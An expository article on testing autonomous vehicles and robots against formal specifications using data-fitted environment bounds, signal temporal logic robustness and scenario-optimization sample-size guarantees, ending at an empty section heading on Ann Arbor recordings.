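# Data-driven chance-constrained testing of autonomous systems in environments that have no model

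## What is being tested, and what takes the place of an environment model

Data-driven chance-constrained testing checks an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a mobile robot, against a precise requirement when nobody has an accurate model of its surroundings. The tester records how the surroundings behave and fits a set of behaviours to the recordings, so that the surroundings stay within the set with high probability. A search program then looks through the set for a behaviour that makes the system fail. The method draws on older work in falsification, which is the automated search for failures in control systems, and in chance constraints, which are constraints that must hold with a stated probability. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) combined the two and tried the result on a pair of simulated robots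 and on a car changing lanes in front of a human driver.

### System, environment and specification

The *system under test* is the controller together with the machine it steers. The *environment* is everything outside the system's control that acts on it, such as other drivers. The *specification* states precisely what every run, the full history of one trial, must satisfy. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists much the same inputs for formal verification in general: a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. The verifier reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, normally gives a *counterexample*, a run that violates the property.

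Specifications usually concern the system and the environment jointly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the example that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians. Examining the vehicle alone cannot establish whether it meets this requirement.

Chen and colleagues write the motion of the whole as

x⁺ = f(x, u, d)

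where x is the present state, u is the controller's input, d is the environment's input and x⁺ is the state that follows. In their lane-change study, x consists of four numbers: the lengthwise and sideways distances between the two vehicles, their difference in speed, and the heading of the autonomous car. The controller chooses that car's acceleration and turning rate (u). The environment's whole contribution is one number, the acceleration of the human-driven car behind (d). The tester knows f and can run the controller. What the tester lacks is the rule by which a human driver picks d.

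Here the environment is the black box, and the tester knows it only from samples. In the wider literature, the term more often refers to the system under test. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and their survey mostly concerns opaque systems in simulated environments. *ROVER* (2025) likewise deals with learned robot policies that an assessor can judge only by their observed behaviour. In other work, both the system and its environment are opaque. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) separates studies with known dynamics and an unknown distribution of disturbances from harder ones in which both are unknown. The lane-change problem resembles the easier kind, except that the "disturbance" is a driver who reacts to the car under test. If the entire closed loop is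 opaque, the tester cannot insert a chosen environment action and has to draw conclusions from samples of whole runs.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A search program needs the specification in a form it can evaluate. The usual choice is *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest units are comparisons, such as "distance ≥ 5 m". Larger formulas join these with "and", "not" and operators that refer to time. Two of the operators do most of the work:

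- □[a,b] φ ("always") holds if φ is true at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") holds if φ is true at some moment in that window.

Chen and colleagues' lane-change specification uses both. Over a horizon of T seconds, it is □[0,T](no collision and within the road) ∧ ◇[0,T](lane change complete), where ∧ means "and". The second half matters because a car that never tried to change lanes would satisfy the first.

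The operators can also be nested. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements used in an annual competition of falsification tools, several of which concern a line of five cars. One requires each gap between consecutive cars to stay above 7.5 for the first 50 seconds. A nested one requires that, at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars is at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds.

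A true-or-false verdict gives a search program little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a run that barely passed from one that passed easily. *Robustness* replaces the verdict with a number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the wider the margin. Fainekos and Pappas developed the idea for a close relative of STL in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) set out the standard rules in full in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. A comparison contributes its margin, so "distance ≥ 5" becomes distance − 5. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

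Take the requirement "always keep at least 5 m apart" and two invented runs, sampled once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 20 | 12 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 9 | |
| Run A, distance − 5 | 15 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4 | **+1.2** |
| Run B, distance (m) | 20 | 11 | 6 | 4.4 | 8 | |
| Run B, distance − 5 | 15 | 6 | 1 | −0.6 | 3 | **−0.6** |

Run A passes with 1.2 m to spare. Run B is a counterexample, and the single bad second decides it.

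The time window can matter as much as the threshold. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early on and none afterwards, the car meets the requirement with a robustness of +0.42, even though it passes 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle throughout, it violates the requirement, and the robustness is −0.21.

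*Falsification* is the search for a run with negative robustness. A program called the *falsifier* varies what the tester allows (here, the environment's actions d over time), simulates the run, computes the robustness and tries to lower it. A negative value shows that a failure exists, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence that there are no failures, because the falsifier may have missed one.

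The minimum and maximum operations mean the number does not vary smoothly, which rules out many efficient optimisers. A formula can also mix metres, radians and engine revolutions, and Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can then dominate the result. A tester can rescale the variables, but must first work out what ranges to expect.

### Three ways to treat an unknown environment

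The most cautious test lets the falsifier choose any physically possible d. A pass would then be a very strong result, because it would not depend on behavioural data or probabilities. Seshia and colleagues point out that engineers have long verified device drivers and cache protocols with environment models that include more behaviours than can really occur. They argue that in rush-hour traffic the same approach is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that the verification becomes useless.

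Both case studies by Chen and colleagues show this. In the robot study, one robot must stay within communication range of another while chasing a moving target. If the only limit on the second robot is its top speed, the falsifier easily finds runs in which the two lose contact. In the lane-change study, a human driver limited only by what the car can do accelerates and blocks the lane change. We learn little about the controller from either failure. Chen and colleagues write that verification against arbitrary behaviour fails "trivially", and most controllers that share space with other agents would fail the same way.

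The opposite approach is to build a full predictive model of the environment. For human drivers, one technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a driver's goals from recorded behaviour. Seshia and colleagues note that its accuracy depends on hand-coded features and on the amount and quality of the data. Human behaviour also varies between drivers in the same situation, and from day to day in the same driver. Testing has to cover unusual responses, which a model can predict poorly even if it predicts typical ones well.

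Chen and colleagues take a middle course and estimate only the limits of what the environment is likely to do in each state. The result is an *environment bound* (they call it a reactive bound, because it changes with the situation). Formally it is a function h(x, d), with h(x, d) ≥ 0 meaning that action d is possible in state x. The set of possible actions in that state is then

S(x) = { d : h(x, d) ≥ 0 }

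and the falsifier may pick only from this set. For the lane change, S(x) comes down to an upper limit on the human driver's acceleration that depends on the positions and speeds of the two cars.

With only a bound, the tester can't find the most likely failure or estimate how often failures will occur, the two tasks Corso and colleagues describe besides falsification. Both tasks need a probability for each environment behaviour, but a bound only separates the actions it admits from those it excludes. A counterexample found inside the bound may therefore be common or rare, and the tester has to go back to the data to find out which.

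### The crossing cars

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how little a tester may need to know about the other driver. Two cars approach a junction at right angles, both starting at distance d from it (here d is a length, not an action). The junction is w wide. The car under test drives at constant speed v, so it is clear of the junction after (d + w)/v seconds. The other car drives at speed u at most, so it cannot enter before d/u seconds have passed. There is no collision if the tested car leaves before the other can enter:

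(d + w)/v < d/u

(The paper prints this with u and v exchanged, which is the condition for the *other* car to clear the junction first.)

Let d = 50 m, w = 10 m and v = 12 m/s. The tested car is clear after 60/12 = 5 seconds. The other car must take longer than that to cover 50 m, so u must stay below 10 m/s. Any driver who stays below that speed is harmless, even one who brakes, hesitates, or speeds up and slows down again.

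Suppose that real drivers approaching this junction never exceed 9 m/s. With a bound of 9 m/s, the controller passes, since the other car arrives after 5.6 seconds at the earliest. If the tester fits the bound loosely and allows 11 m/s, the falsifier will send the other car in after about 4.5 seconds, while the tested car is still in the junction. The controller then fails because of a speed that no real driver reaches. Setting the bound too low is worse. If some drivers do reach 11 m/s and the bound is 9 m/s, the controller passes and the test misses a real danger.

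The worst case can lie inside the bound, which is one reason to search the whole bound instead of trying only its corners. At a constant speed above 14.4 m/s, the other car clears the junction before the tested car arrives, so among constant speeds, only those between 10 and 14.4 m/s put both cars in the junction together.

### The logical form of the test

Chen and colleagues state what the tester wants to establish as an implication:

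Σ ∧ φ₀ ∧ φ_c ∧ φ_e ⇒ φ_p

Every run that meets the conditions on the left must also meet the one on the right. For the crossing cars the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Σ | dynamics | distance covered equals speed times time |
| φ₀ | initial condition | both cars start 50 m away |
| φ_c | controller | the tested car holds 12 m/s |
| φ_e | environment assumption | the other car stays below 10 m/s |
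| φ_p | performance specification | the cars are never in the junction together |

The tester already has every term except φ_e, and without φ_e the implication is usually false. A counterexample is a run that satisfies every term on the left of the implication but violates φ_p.

A strong enough φ_e makes the implication true for almost any controller. For example, the junction is safe if we assume that the other car never moves. Seshia and colleagues proposed looking for environment assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the specification but ideally as weak as possible. They also want the system to monitor these assumptions while it operates, so that it can detect when one stops holding. Chen and colleagues use data to rule out overly strong assumptions, by requiring the bound to contain the recorded behaviour.

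Chen and colleagues fit φ_e to *snapshots*, each holding the state and the environment's action at a single instant, so φ_e can only take the form "always φ", where φ refers to one moment at a time. It can express "at this gap and this speed difference, the driver behind does not accelerate beyond a given limit", but not "the driver behind yields within two seconds", which refers to more than one moment.

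### How probable the assumption has to be

No finite set of recordings can show that drivers *never* leave the bound. The tester asks instead that they rarely do, which is the chance constraint. Take a new snapshot (x, d) from the same source as the recorded ones. The probability that it falls outside the bound is

V(h) = P{ h(x, d) < 0 }

and the chance constraint is V(h) ≤ ε. Put the other way round, the environment's action lies inside the bound with probability at least 1 − ε. The tester chooses the *violation level* ε. With ε = 0.01, at most one new snapshot in a hundred may fall outside.

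This probability is an average over all the situations in which snapshots arise, so it may not hold in each situation separately. If a certain kind of near-miss makes up half a percent of all snapshots, the bound could be wrong in every one of them and still satisfy ε = 0.01. The probability also does not apply to whole runs, which contain many snapshots and so have many chances to leave the bound.

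A second probability comes in because the tester never observes V(h). The tester has N samples, fits a bound h_N to them, and could have been unlucky in the draw. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, mention the extreme case of drawing the same sample N times over. The *confidence parameter* β limits the probability of such bad luck:

P^N{ V(h_N) > ε } ≤ β

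The inner probability, V, concerns the next snapshot, and the outer one, P^N, concerns the N samples already collected. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives them separate symbols for this reason. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, if a million testers each collected their own data and fitted their own bound, on average at most one would get a bound that misses more than 1% of new snapshots. No tester could tell from the training data alone whether their own bound missed that many.

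The same inequality appears wherever someone fits a set to samples. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the states that a system can reach, where V is the probability that an unseen sample lands outside the estimated set. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues also has this nested form, though they write the limit on the outer probability as a formula instead of using the letter β.

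A tester can make β, the risk of an unlucky sample, negligible with little extra data, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, give 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical values for β, and Campi and colleagues go down to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰. Halving ε roughly doubles the data required, so the tester can concentrate on reducing ε. The tester doesn't need to know the probability distribution behind the environment's behaviour, but the samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the behaviour the system will later meet.

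## Replacing a probability constraint with sampled constraints

A tester wants the tightest environment bound that still meets the chance constraint V(h) ≤ ε. Finding it is an optimisation problem in which one of the constraints limits a probability. Planners of oil production faced the same kind of problem in the 1950s.

### Rules that hold almost all the time

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned this approach into a general method and named it.

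Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall how chance constraints came about. They had first modelled the oil company's problem as a game against nature, in which the plan must survive the worst weather the rules allow. This gave nature a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not suit the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather made that impossible under any plan, and the company had already fallen short several times. The planners therefore wanted a rule that would almost always hold, and they wrote it as a constraint with a minimum probability of being met. A falsifier with no limits on the environment sets up the same game against nature, and the assumption of malevolence does not suit other drivers either.

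In general form, let θ be the list of numbers that the tester can adjust, such as the coefficients of the bound h. Let c(θ) be the cost to minimise, for example the size of the set that h describes. Let z be one random sample (here a snapshot of state and action), and let g(θ, z) ≤ 0 be the demand that this sample makes on θ. For an environment bound, g is simply −h(x, d), so the demand is that the snapshot lies inside the bound. The chance-constrained problem is

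minimise c(θ) subject to P{ g(θ, z) > 0 } ≤ ε

The tester cannot evaluate the constraint, because P is the unknown distribution of the environment's behaviour. Even if P were known, the problem could still be hard to solve, because the values of θ that meet the constraint often do not form a *convex* set, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Efficient solvers depend on convexity, because in a convex problem a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

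The set of acceptable θ can be non-convex even when each sample's constraint is convex. Suppose θ is a single number, 1% of samples require θ ≤ 0, another 1% require θ ≥ 1, and the rest impose no constraint. With ε = 0.01, any θ ≤ 0 is acceptable because it violates only the second constraint, and any θ ≥ 1 is acceptable because it violates only the first. Values between 0 and 1 are unacceptable because they violate both constraints, and so fail on 2% of samples. The acceptable values therefore form two separate pieces, and a problem with many variables can have a great many such pieces.

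Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the probability with a convex formula that errs on the safe side. According to *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010), such approximations appear to work only when the random quantities are independent of one another and enter the constraint linearly. The position, speed and acceleration of a human driver meet neither condition.

A *scenario program* drops the probability and imposes one ordinary constraint for each recorded sample:

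minimise c(θ) subject to g(θ, z₁) ≤ 0, …, g(θ, z_N) ≤ 0

If each constraint is convex in θ, so is the whole problem, and standard software can solve it. The problem doesn't contain P or the violation level ε. Instead, the tester accounts for ε by choosing N large enough that the solution very probably satisfies the chance constraint too. Calafiore and Campi (2005) began this line of work in *Uncertain Convex Programs* by showing that the solution violates only a small share of the constraints that were never drawn if N is large enough.

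### Support constraints

Most samples don't affect the solution. Suppose the tester fits a single number, an upper limit on the other driver's acceleration, and makes it as low as the data allow. The limit then equals the highest recorded acceleration, and deleting any other sample doesn't change it.

A *support constraint* is a sampled constraint whose removal would lower the optimal cost. The fitted limit has one support constraint. Wooding and colleagues give the example of the shortest interval that contains a set of points on a line. It has two variables (the centre and the half-width) and two support constraints (the leftmost and rightmost points). The smallest circle around points in a plane has three variables and at most three support constraints.

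A convex scenario program with n variables that has a solution never has more than n support constraints, however many samples it uses. If the constraints contradict one another, there can be n + 1. With one variable, for example, θ ≥ 1 and θ ≤ −1 are both support constraints, because removing either makes the problem solvable and so lowers its cost, which counts as infinite when there is no solution. *Helly's dimension*, written ζ, is the smallest number that bounds the count of support constraints with probability one for every N. It is at most n for problems that always have a solution and at most n + 1 otherwise. It can be much smaller than n, and Grammatico (2016) derives lower values for problems with particular structure, which reduces the number of samples they need.

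A thought experiment explains why few support constraints mean reliable predictions. Take N + 1 samples and set one aside at random. Fit the solution to the other N and check whether the sample set aside violates it. It does so only if adding it would raise the cost, that is, only if it is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1 samples. There are at most ζ of those, and each sample is equally likely to be the one set aside. The chance of a violation is therefore at most

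ζ / (N + 1)

For a problem with 11 variables that always has a solution, 10,000 samples bring the bound on the average violation probability to 0.11%. The argument does not use the distribution's shape. But the average is over all the data sets the tester could have drawn, and the tester has only one, so the guarantee P^N{ V > ε } ≤ β must also account for unlucky data sets.

### One variable

For the single acceleration limit, a few lines are enough to prove the guarantee. Let a be the acceleration that a new sample exceeds with probability exactly ε. The fitted limit is the highest of N recorded values. It misses more than a share ε of future samples only if it lies below a, which requires all N recorded values to lie below a. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and they are independent, so the probability of a bad fit is (1 − ε)^N. The tester needs

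(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

With ε = β = 0.01, this gives N = 459. Keeping ε the same but making an unlucky fit ten thousand times less probable (β = 10⁻⁶) takes about three times as much data, N = 1,375.

Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, recommends removing β from the discussion, since making it very small requires few additional samples. The tester sets β to about 10⁻¹⁰ and treats V ≤ ε as practically certain. The remaining risk is so remote that a designer would do better to worry about the other simplifications in the model. In testing, the assumption that recorded drivers resemble future ones is a much more likely source of error than β.

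### Many variables

With several variables, the tester does not know in advance which samples will turn out to be the support constraints. An early bound by Calafiore and Campi covers every possibility. Pick any n of the N samples and solve the problem with those alone. If the result has a violation probability above ε, the other N − n samples all satisfy it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−n). There are C(N, n) ways to pick n samples out of N, and adding up the risks gives

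P^N{ V > ε } ≤ C(N, n) (1 − ε)^(N−n)

The sum gives a looser bound than necessary because it treats the C(N, n) groups as separate chances of failure, although only one of them determines the solution in any given data set. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, attribute the next bound's improvement to this fact. If the group is always unique, the possible data sets divide into C(N, n) non-overlapping classes, and the risk can be calculated exactly.

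In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, arrived at the sharper result for problems that always have a solution:

P^N{ V > ε } ≤ Φ(ε; n − 1, N), where Φ(ε; q, N) = Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed over j = 0, …, q

The right-hand side is a *binomial tail*, the probability of at most n − 1 successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. With n = 1, only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, which is the formula for the acceleration limit. The bound holds with equality for *fully supported* problems, which have exactly n support constraints with probability one. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing more about the problem than its number of variables.

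Calafiore's proof of the binomial tail bound is easy to follow. It starts with the case where every data set has exactly ζ support constraints and these alone reproduce the solution.

1. Exactly one group of ζ samples supports the solution. The order of the samples carries no information, so each group has the same probability of being that one, 1/C(N, ζ).
2. Take one particular group, solve the problem with it alone, and let v be the violation probability of the result. The group supports the full problem only if the other N − ζ samples all satisfy this result, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−ζ).
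3. Averaged over the possible values of v, this probability must equal 1/C(N, ζ) for every N. Only one distribution of v makes that true: v is at most α with probability α^ζ.
4. With the distribution of v known, integrate (1 − v)^(N−ζ) from v = ε to 1 to find the probability that the group supports the solution and is also bad. Multiplied by the number of groups, this gives Φ(ε; ζ − 1, N).

Surprisingly, the environment's distribution no longer appears in the calculation at the third step. When a data set has fewer than ζ support constraints, Calafiore adds other samples, chosen by an arbitrary ranking, until the group has ζ members. This can only raise the calculated violation probability, so the equality becomes an upper bound.

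### Problems that may have no solution

The requirement that every possible draw has a solution excludes, for instance, linear programs with normally distributed coefficients, because a normal variable occasionally takes values extreme enough to make the constraints contradictory. It also excludes the earlier example with the rare constraints θ ≤ 0 and θ ≥ 1. A set of 459 samples includes both constraints about 98% of the time, and then no θ satisfies them all, even though the chance-constrained problem has many solutions.

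Campi and Garatti's formula does not hold for all such problems, although they suggested, without a proof, that it did. Calafiore found a counterexample based on a fair coin toss. The problem is to minimize a single number θ. If the coin lands heads, θ must be at least 1, and if it lands tails, θ must lie between −2 and −1. The tester draws two samples. With probability 0.5 they differ, and there is no solution. Otherwise they agree, and the tester gets a solution that violates the next sample with probability 0.5. For ε = 0.4, the probability of getting a solution whose violation probability exceeds ε is therefore 0.5, while the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6² = 0.36.

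His Theorem 3.3 corrects the count by using Helly's dimension:

P^N{ V > ε } ≤ Φ(ε; ζ − 1, N) ≤ Φ(ε; n, N)

For problems that may be unsolvable, ζ can be n + 1, so the sum has one more term. In the coin example, the limit rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, which is correct but not very informative. The theorem limits the probability that a solution exists and is bad. If the data admit no solution, the tester has neither a bound nor a guarantee.

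### What the guarantee assumes

Three assumptions carry most of the weight:

- The samples are independent and come from a single distribution, which also produces the next sample. Without this, the samples are not interchangeable, and neither the thought experiment nor the proof works.
- For each fixed sample, the constraint is convex in the adjustable numbers θ. It need not be convex in the sample. A bound may therefore contain squares and products of speeds and distances, provided the coefficients in front of them enter in a convex way. The classifier that Chen and colleagues use as their environment bound relies on this freedom.
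- The tester fixes the objective and the list of variables before looking at the data. If the objective changes with the sample, a handful of samples may no longer determine the solution. A tester who reshapes the bound after a failed search can breach this assumption without noticing.

The solution must also be unique, which a tie-breaking rule can ensure, and the problem must be *non-degenerate*, meaning that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution. Repeated values can break the second condition. If two recorded drivers share the highest acceleration, deleting either one changes nothing, so neither is a support constraint, even though the pair determines the limit. Sensor data rounded to one decimal place will often contain such ties. Calafiore shows that tiny perturbations of the constraints restore non-degeneracy in many cases, for example when the set of admissible solutions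 always has some interior.

### An example with eleven variables

Take a bound with 11 adjustable coefficients, 10,000 independent samples and β = 10⁻⁶. Setting each formula equal to β and solving numerically for ε gives:

| Bound | Right-hand side | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi | C(N, 11) (1 − ε)^(N−11) | 0.97% |
| Campi and Garatti, solution always exists | Φ(ε; 10, N) | 0.34% |
| Calafiore, solution may not exist | Φ(ε; 11, N) | 0.36% |

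The newer theory thus supports a claim almost three times as strong from the same data and fitted bound. Dropping the assumption that a solution always exists weakens the claim very little.

For a calculation by hand, Calafiore derives a simpler sufficient condition:

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + ζ − 1)

For ζ = 11, the bound gives ε = 0.48% in this example, so it is safe but requires more data than necessary. It shows that the number of samples grows linearly with the number of variables.

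The number of samples required grows more slowly than the number of coefficients. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, a problem with one variable needs 1,375 samples, and a problem with 11 variables that always has a solution needs about 3,430. A more flexible bound is therefore practical, provided that the samples are independent. Ten thousand snapshots from a hundred drives don't meet this condition, because snapshots from the same drive are correlated.

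### Discarding samples

The solution to a scenario program has to satisfy every sample, so one extreme driver or one faulty sensor reading can widen the bound. The tester may prefer to discard a few samples and refit. The new solution violates the discarded samples, which weakens its guarantee.

If the tester discards r samples, the limit on the risk according to Calafiore becomes

P^N{ V > ε } ≤ C(r + ζ − 1, r) Φ(ε; r + ζ − 1, N)

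Almost any rule can be used to choose which samples to drop, provided that it does not depend on the order in which the samples arrived and that the final solution violates every dropped sample. A greedy rule deletes the sample whose removal lowers the objective most, solves the problem again, and repeats. Another rule uses the Lagrange multipliers that the solver already computes, which measure how strongly each constraint keeps the objective from falling further. Trying every possible set of r samples finds the best choice but quickly requires too much computation.

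For Helly's dimension 5, β = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01, Calafiore calculates these sample sizes:

| Samples discarded | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,134 |
| 10 | 5,980 |
| 50 | 13,370 |
| 100 | 21,060 |

In the example with 11 variables, again assuming that a solution always exists, discarding 10 of the 10,000 samples raises ε from 0.34% to about 0.68%. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos use a stricter procedure, removing the samples in successive rounds and solving the problem again after each round. Their bound doesn't have the factor in front of Φ, which would lower ε to about 0.50%, but this requires further assumptions and more computing. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) compares their bound with the others.

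Discarding samples also makes the scenario program a closer approximation of the chance-constrained problem. The chance-constrained problem permits some violations, so a scenario solution that satisfies all N sampled constraints is usually more cautious than necessary. Calafiore proves that with suitable N and r, and the best choice of samples to discard, the scenario program's optimal objective value can be made arbitrarily close to that of the chance-constrained problem.

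In most applications of the theory, a lower objective value is welcome. In testing, however, each discarded snapshot is a recording of the environment's behaviour that the falsifier can no longer use after the refit. The mathematics is the same whether the snapshot is a corrupted reading or shows a driver who really did accelerate into the gap. A tester should therefore look at every snapshot before dropping it, and keep the ones that show real behaviour unless there is a good reason not to.

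### Judging the risk afterwards

All the formulas so far use an upper bound on the number of support constraints that is set before seeing the data. The solution often has fewer. The *wait and judge* approach counts them after solving and bases the guarantee on that count.

Wooding and colleagues state the result as follows. Let k be the *complexity* of the solution, the size of the smallest group of samples from which the solver would reconstruct it. For each possible k, let t(k) be the solution between 0 and 1 of

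(β/N) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summed over i = k, …, N − 1

Then V exceeds 1 − t(k), evaluated at the observed k, with probability at most β. (If k = N, the guarantee is the empty one, V ≤ 1.) For 10,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, a few values are:

| Observed complexity k | Guaranteed ε |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27% |
| 7 | 0.33% |
| 11 | 0.41% |

With 11 variables and a problem that always has a solution, the ordinary binomial tail gives 0.34%. Waiting therefore gives a better figure if the solution depends on seven samples or fewer, and a worse one if it depends on eleven. A tester who wants to calculate both figures and report the better one has to divide β between them.

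The larger benefit comes when the number of variables does not indicate the number of support constraints, as in a bound with hundreds of coefficients. In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) show that for large N the guaranteed risk approaches k/N, whatever the value of k. Their upper limit requires a property they call *preference*, but not non-degeneracy. Preference means that if the algorithm does not choose a given group of samples from a data set to represent it, the algorithm will not choose that group after one more sample is added. Under further conditions, which exclude repeated values, they also obtain a lower limit on the risk, and the two limits converge as N grows.

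Finding k can be difficult. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, point out that the work typically grows exponentially with N and that the resulting guarantee is still somewhat conservative. For teams that repeatedly solve similar problems, such as a test group that refits a bound to each month's recordings, they instead propose estimating the distribution of the risk from earlier rounds and using it to choose the next sample size. This requires measuring the risk of each earlier solution, usually with extra samples.

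For convex problems the number of samples needed is manageable, and the open-source Scen-Opt toolbox of Wooding and colleagues solves linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, three standard families of convex problem. Each comes in four versions. The robust version enforces every sampled constraint. The relaxed version can violate some samples for a penalty, so the optimiser chooses which to discard. The regularised version pulls the solution towards a reference value, and the fourth combines relaxation with regularisation.

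To find the complexity, the program collects the constraints with non-zero multipliers, solves the problem again with only those, and checks that the optimal value is unchanged. It then removes superfluous constraints one at a time. Samples that a relaxed solution violates count towards k, so they raise the reported risk. The program outputs an upper and a lower limit on V. The upper limit holds for any solution that the toolbox computes. The lower limit requires non-degeneracy. The program warns when it detects degeneracy in the drawn samples, but it cannot check samples that have not been drawn.

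### Problems that are not convex

The theory uses convexity only to guarantee that a few samples determine the solution, so much of it still applies to an algorithm that has this property for another reason. The *compression size* of an algorithm is the smallest number d such that any data set has a subset of at most d samples from which the algorithm produces the same answer as from the whole set. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 for machine learning. The resulting bound is C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−d), the same expression as the early bound for convex programs.

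Berger tightened it in 2025. For an algorithm whose answer satisfies every sample, he proves

P^N{ V > ε } ≤ C(N, d) · min over m of (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d)

where m runs from d to N. Choosing m = d gives back the old bound, so the new one is never worse. The algorithm has to ignore the order of the samples, and its answer must not change when someone adds a sample that the answer already satisfies. The bound requires neither convexity nor non-degeneracy. With d = 11, N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶ it yields ε = 0.39%, compared with 0.97% for the old compression bound and 0.34% for the binomial tail.

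For data with ties, the tester loses about 0.05 percentage points and no longer needs an assumption that, as Berger notes, nobody can check when the distribution is unknown. Berger also gives a version for discarded samples. This version improves on the older bound that makes the same assumptions roughly when d exceeds the number of discards.

Compression is one of two well-known ways to get a guarantee. The other uses the *VC dimension*, a measure of flexibility from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of constraints that the algorithm's possible answers can satisfy or violate in every combination. If the VC dimension is finite, enough data will make the risk as small as the tester likes.

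Berger and Jungers (2025) show in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* that neither property is necessary for an algorithm to be reliable. One of their examples is a convex scenario program in the plane that has an infinite VC dimension but still has a guarantee, because two samples are enough to determine its solution. In another example, each sample forbids one whole number and the algorithm returns the smallest number still allowed. If the data forbid 0 to 99, the answer is 100, and leaving out any one of those hundred samples changes it. The number of samples that matter therefore has no upper limit, but the guarantee holds because the VC dimension is 1. A tester whose fitting method fails one criterion should therefore try the other before rejecting the method.

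The same paper gives a condition under which no amount of data can provide a guarantee that holds for all distributions. The condition is that there are collections of constraints, of every size, such that whichever of the constraints the algorithm sees, its answer satisfies exactly those and violates all the rest. If N samples are drawn from such a collection of 2N equally likely constraints, the answer violates every constraint that was not drawn, which is at least half of the collection. Berger and Jungers call the size of the largest such collection the *dVC dimension*. They show that a finite dVC dimension is necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient.

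One example applies the test to a robot that has to get from one point to another around a barrier whose angle varies at random. An algorithm that computes the shortest path of any shape around all the recorded barriers has an infinite dVC dimension, so more recordings do not make it dependable. If the path has to be a parabola, a single barrier that touches the curve determines the path, so the compression size is 1 and the guarantee for one variable applies.

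An environment bound can fail in the same way. A fitted set made up of only the recorded snapshots would be the smallest set that contains all the data, but it would exclude practically every future snapshot, because two drivers hardly ever produce exactly the same numbers. The guarantee depends on restricting the bound to a family of shapes that a few snapshots can determine.

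## Collecting environment data and choosing what counts as one sample

The sample-size formulas use the number of independent samples, but a recording of traffic is a continuous stream, so the tester has to decide where one sample ends and the next begins. This decision can change the guarantee by a factor of a hundred, even if the recording and the fitted bound stay the same.

### What a recording has to contain

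Each record must contain the environment's action d and the state x in which it took that action. For the two robots, Chen and colleagues record both positions and the second robot's velocity. For the lane change, they need the human driver's acceleration and the four numbers that make up x.

Leaving something out of x makes the bound looser. Suppose drivers brake hard for lorries, but the recordings omit the lorries. The same distances and speeds then appear sometimes with hard braking and sometimes without, so the bound has to allow both, whether or not there is a lorry. The guarantee still holds as long as lorries stay as common as they were in the data, but the falsifier can use hard braking in situations where no driver would brake. Some context is never available. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues,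 2026) points out that an automated vehicle has no direct access to other road users' intentions or planned manoeuvres.

The lane-change state describes only one neighbouring car. On a busy road the number of neighbours varies, and a list of their positions would change with the order of the cars. *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a fixed set of features that describe the traffic around a car. If a position has no vehicle, its feature takes a default value.

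The tester should also record which driver, trip and site each sample came from. The bound does not use these labels, but without them nobody can tell later which samples are independent.

### The Ann Arbor recordings

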